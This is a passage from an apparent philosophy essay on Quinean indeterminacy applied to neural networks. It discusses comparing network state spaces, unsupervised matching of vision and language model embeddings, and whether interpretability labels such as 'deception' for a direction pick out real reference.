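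Wright had another criterion, psychological simplicity, which favors the scheme that credits speakers with simpler concepts. It could count against even schemes like this one. Presumably nobody can think about undetached rabbit parts without the concept of a rabbit, but a child can think about rabbits without ever having thought about undetached parts.

Calvo Garzon answered, in the thesis and in an article of 2000, that the criterion depends on what thinking is like. Some philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, hold that people think in a language-like code, in which complex thoughts are strings of mental symbols. The concept of an undetached rabbit part would then contain the symbol for *rabbit*, and the concept of a rabbit would in that sense be simpler. As an alternative, he considered a recurrent network designed by Jeff Elman, which reads a sentence word by word and learns to predict the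 next word. At each step the network's hidden layer receives its own previous activations along with the new word, so its state depends on what came before. After training, words with similar uses have nearby states, and a sentence such as "boy who boys chase chases boy" traces a path through the space of states. No state along the path is a string that contains another state. If people think in this way, Calvo Garzon argued, psychological simplicity favors neither rabbits nor their parts.

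Current language models also learn by prediction and compute with vectors, but the choice between a code of symbols and Elman's network now looks too narrow, because a vector can be a sum of reusable pieces if the same step works for many words. Suppose that in some model the vector for "rabbit" is r = (1, 0), the step from a thing to its parts is p = (0, 1), and the vector for "rabbit part" is r + p = (1, 1). The last vector looks like a compound that contains r, so someone on Wright's side could argue that the model represents rabbits more simply than their parts.

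Suppose these are vectors in the last representation of a next-token predictor. Another model can have the same vectors transformed by the invertible map (a, b) → (a − b, b) and still assign the same probabilities.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Step to a part | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| "Rabbit part" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In model 2, "rabbit part" uses one coordinate, as "rabbit" does, and the step uses two. "Rabbit part" is the sum of "rabbit" and the step, but "rabbit" is also "rabbit part" minus the step, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which vectors are basic. Calvo Garzon's conclusion therefore holds up better than his reason for it, because networks have more reusable structure than he allowed, but that structure doesn't by itself sort concepts into simple and complex ones.

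His concession about a language-like code may also be too generous. A mental symbol with no parts could still be true of rabbit parts. English speakers need three words for "undetached rabbit part", but this shows only that English has no short word for it. Wright's criterion needs the further premise that simple symbols stand for rabbits rather than undetached parts, and a follower of Quine would ask what supports it.

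### Comparing state spaces

Philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about how to compare networks. Paul Churchland held that a state of a network represents what it does because of its position among the network's other states. He illustrated this with two imaginary networks that recognize the faces of four families, each with a point in its hidden space for each family's typical face. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that his account gives no way to tell when two networks represent the same thing, because their spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and a position in one space isn't a position in the other.

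In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing networks by the distances between their states instead of the states' positions. For each network, they computed the distance between its states for every pair of inputs, then measured how well the two sets of distances agreed. They found close agreement between networks that had learned to classify colours from differently encoded inputs. Churchland took this to support a robust theory of translation between networks. Calvo Garzon replied that this kind of similarity still allows several translations of one network into another.

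Whether the distances between faces determine the right pairing depends on the shape the faces form. If the four typical faces lie at the corners of a square in both networks, 8 of the 24 ways to pair them up keep every distance the same, one for each of the square's four rotations and four reflections. If the faces form an irregular shape whose six distances are all different, only the right pairing keeps every distance the same.

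The distances between concepts never match exactly across real networks, so near-automorphisms, which are reshufflings that change the distances only slightly, matter too. Here are some invented distances between three concepts in a vision model and a language model.

| Pair | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Cat and airplane | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog and airplane | 6.0 | 5.8 |

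We can score a pairing by adding up the squared differences between corresponding distances. The right pairing scores 0.17 and the one that swaps cat and dog scores 1.17, so a learner who looks for the lowest score finds the right pairing without any examples. But if the distance from dog to airplane were 5.2 in the vision model and 5.1 in the language model, the right pairing would score 0.14 and the swapped one 0.06. This is because cats and dogs would be at nearly the same distance from airplanes, and the small disagreements between the models would outweigh the difference.

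### Matching pictures with words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used a score of this kind to match vision models with language models. For each class of picture, such as "cat", they separately averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs and a language model's vectors for several phrases containing the class name. Without using captioned pictures, they looked for the pairing of picture classes and names that made the distances agree best. Ten classes have about 3.6 million possible pairings, so a computer can check them all.

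They tried more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. Most combinations got more than 10% of the classes right, the score expected from guessing. The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model trained on pictures without labels. In the combinations they highlight, it reached 80% on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs, and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes.

A pairing whose score is close to the minimum can still be mostly wrong. In one comparison of search methods, the best possible pairing scored 0.32 and matched every class correctly. A faster method found pairings that averaged 0.55, much better than the 1.81 of random pairings, but it matched only 38% of the classes correctly.

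Larger sets were harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues chose subsets of the classes in two data sets of 100 classes each, and accurately matched many of the subsets with fewer than about 40 classes. But they chose subsets in which the two models' distances already agreed well under the correct pairing. Their result shows that such subsets exist, but selecting them this way required knowing the answers. CLIP usually did best on the larger sets, but it learned from pictures with captions, so its agreement with a language model is less surprising. Even networks with random parameters agreed better under the correct pairing than under shuffled ones, so some of the agreement doesn't come from learning.

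They also built a classifier without using any labelled pictures. A program sorted the vectors of unlabelled photographs into ten clusters, and the matching method gave each cluster one of the ten class names. The best combination classified 51.1% of the photographs correctly, well below what ordinary training achieves. But in the neuro-symbolic tasks described earlier, a network that swapped 0 and 1 needed at least one labelled example to correct it. Here the language model's training text took the place of that example, because it included what people had written about how cats, dogs and airplanes relate to one another.

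### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated whole spaces instead of matching lists. They worked with embedding models, which turn a passage of text into one vector and place passages with similar meanings close together. They took a million passages for one model and a million different passages for another, and trained a translator, vec2vec, on the two sets of vectors. The translator never received two vectors for the same passage. It had to satisfy four demands at once:

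- A second network, trained to detect translated vectors, can't distinguish them from genuine ones.
- A vector that passes into the translator's shared internal space and back to its own space comes out nearly unchanged.
- So does a vector that goes into the other model's space and back.
- Translation preserves how similar the vectors are to one another.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues embedded new passages with both models, translated one set of vectors, and checked whether each translated vector was closest to the other model's own vector for the same passage. They compared 8,192 passages at a time, or 800 for tweets. The table covers pairs of models built on different underlying networks. Three of the models shared an underlying network, and their spaces were similar enough that the vectors nearly always matched without translation.

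| Material | Right match |
|---|---|
| Text like the training passages | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 60% |
| Translation into CLIP | 0% to 35% |
| Translation out of CLIP | 0% to 72% |

The results for familiar text are remarkable because a standard matching method got almost none right, even when given vectors of the same passages from both models. But the procedure is fragile. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of several components, including the round-trip requirement, the score for the pair they tested fell to zero. The score was 1% with only 10,000 vectors from one of the models and 81% with 50,000. Training also depends heavily on the random starting parameters. In an experiment with fifteen runs per pair, fourteen reached 80% for related models, but only three did for unrelated ones. The researchers kept the best of several runs for the main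 results, and someone without matching passages would need a way to tell which runs had worked.

If the vectors formed a round Gaussian cloud, like the ball's size and brightness in the earlier example, we could apply any rotation after a correct translation and still meet all four demands, but nearly every match would be wrong. The rotated vectors would have the same distribution as genuine ones and be as similar to one another as before, and they would return unchanged if the translator undid the rotation on the way back. The translator's success is therefore evidence that the vectors of real text form an irregular cloud. This seems likely anyway, because people write about some subjects far more than others, and some subjects are much closer together than others.

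### What a match establishes

A successful match gives us a translation manual that pairs the states of one system with those of another. Sometimes only one manual fits the evidence. At least for irregular arrangements and systems that agree closely enough, this counts somewhat against Calvo Garzon's claim that several translations are always available.

Even a unique translation between two systems doesn't settle what either system's states stand for. If the states that stand for cats in both models stood for cherries instead, and vice versa, no vector would change. The similarity scores would therefore stay the same, and the matching procedure would pair the same states as before.

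A match with a system that perceives could do more to settle what a language model's states refer to. Photographs of cats cause a vision model's "cat" state and photographs of cherries don't, so on a causal theory of reference the permuted interpretation of that state is wrong. If we then translate the language model's state into the vision model's, we have a reason to say that it is about cats too. But that reason is only as good as the translation. Nothing in the language model ever used the vision model, and the resemblance between them could be accidental. A map of one town isn't about another town that happens to have the same street plan.

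The resemblance between the two systems is probably not an accident, because people saw cats and wrote about them, and other people photographed them. But then it is this shared history that connects the systems to cats, and the match is evidence of that history. Causes also don't settle whether a label refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, so the same ambiguity remains in both systems when they are matched.

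### From alignment to meaning

Søgaard draws the stronger conclusion that language models must have more than inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another. Some researchers grant models only this kind and not referential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to the world. Søgaard argues that if they were right, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from two models without supervision, yet people can.

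The premise looks false. A program that aligns two languages relies on the relations among the words in each. If "dog" is related to "bark" and "leash" much as "Hund" is related to "bellen" and "Leine", the program can pair the words using inferential relations alone. We should expect alignment if both models have learned inferential relations and the two communities talk about similar things.

Søgaard claims only what he calls weak referential semantics, which is reference to some representation of the world, such as a vision model's vectors. Strong referential semantics would be reference to the world itself. Weak reference is hard to distinguish from translation, and a follower of Quine could accept it.

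Søgaard also considers Newman's objection that structure is trivial. He replies that the distances in a language model are fixed in advance, so a match with another system is not trivial. This is right about matches between systems, because the distances on both sides are given and a match can fail, as it did for many classes of picture. But the reply doesn't apply to matches between a model and the cats themselves. To match a model's distances with distances between animals, someone has to decide which relation between animals counts as distance, and Newman's point was that there are far too many candidates. Lewis's naturalness might pick one, but Søgaard doesn't appeal to it. He requires that the relations in a model be interpretable, meaning that some of them correspond to dimensions we recognize, so his account again depends on an interpreter with her own language.

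Søgaard's best argument comes from Nicholas Shea's work on mental representation. Shea holds that a structural correspondence can give a system's states content if the system uses the correspondence and if it explains, without further intermediaries, why the system succeeds. Søgaard cites findings that language models perform better the more their structure resembles that of other languages' models or of knowledge bases. These findings fit Shea's condition, but they are correlations, and greater size or better training might improve both performance and resemblance. To test whether the correspondence explains the performance, someone would have to disturb it, keep the rest of the model the same, and see whether performance fell. If it did, that would support the claim about reference, which would no longer rest on alignment alone.

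### Labels as translations

Someone who finds all these arguments inconclusive could take a deflationary view of labels. On this view, "v stands for deception" means only that "deception" is the best translation of v into the interpreter's own language. The interpreter takes her own words at face value, as Quine recommended, so her word "deception" refers to deception. The deflationist holds that there is no further relation between v and deception to discover.

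Labels for directions, like translations of sentences, can be good or bad. Quine's linguist tried to match sentences by the circumstances in which people would assent to them. An interpreter of a network tries to find a label that fits both the inputs that give high readings and the effects of steering. If readings along v are high for honest mistakes as well as lies, "falsehood" is a better label than "deception". If one word fits the readings and another fits the effects of steering, she can use both, as a dictionary gives two senses for one word. If "deceptive answers" and "undetached parts of deceptive answers" fit equally well, she can pick the shorter one without worrying that she has missed something.

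Deflationism has a drawback when a direction tracks a property that English has no word for. The direction has no translation until somebody extends the language, and the deflationist can't say that it stood for that property before then. Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish" was a word for such a property.

The view also makes it harder to say when a network is wrong. Suppose v is high for lies and also for sarcasm, as when someone says "Lovely weather" in a storm. One interpreter translates v as "deception" and says the network mistakes sarcasm for deception. Another translates it as "saying what one doesn't believe" and finds no mistake. A causal theorist could look at what training selected the direction for. A deflationist can only compare how well the two translations fit the rest of the network and how useful they are. If she wants to detect lies, she has to deal with the sarcastic texts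 under either translation.
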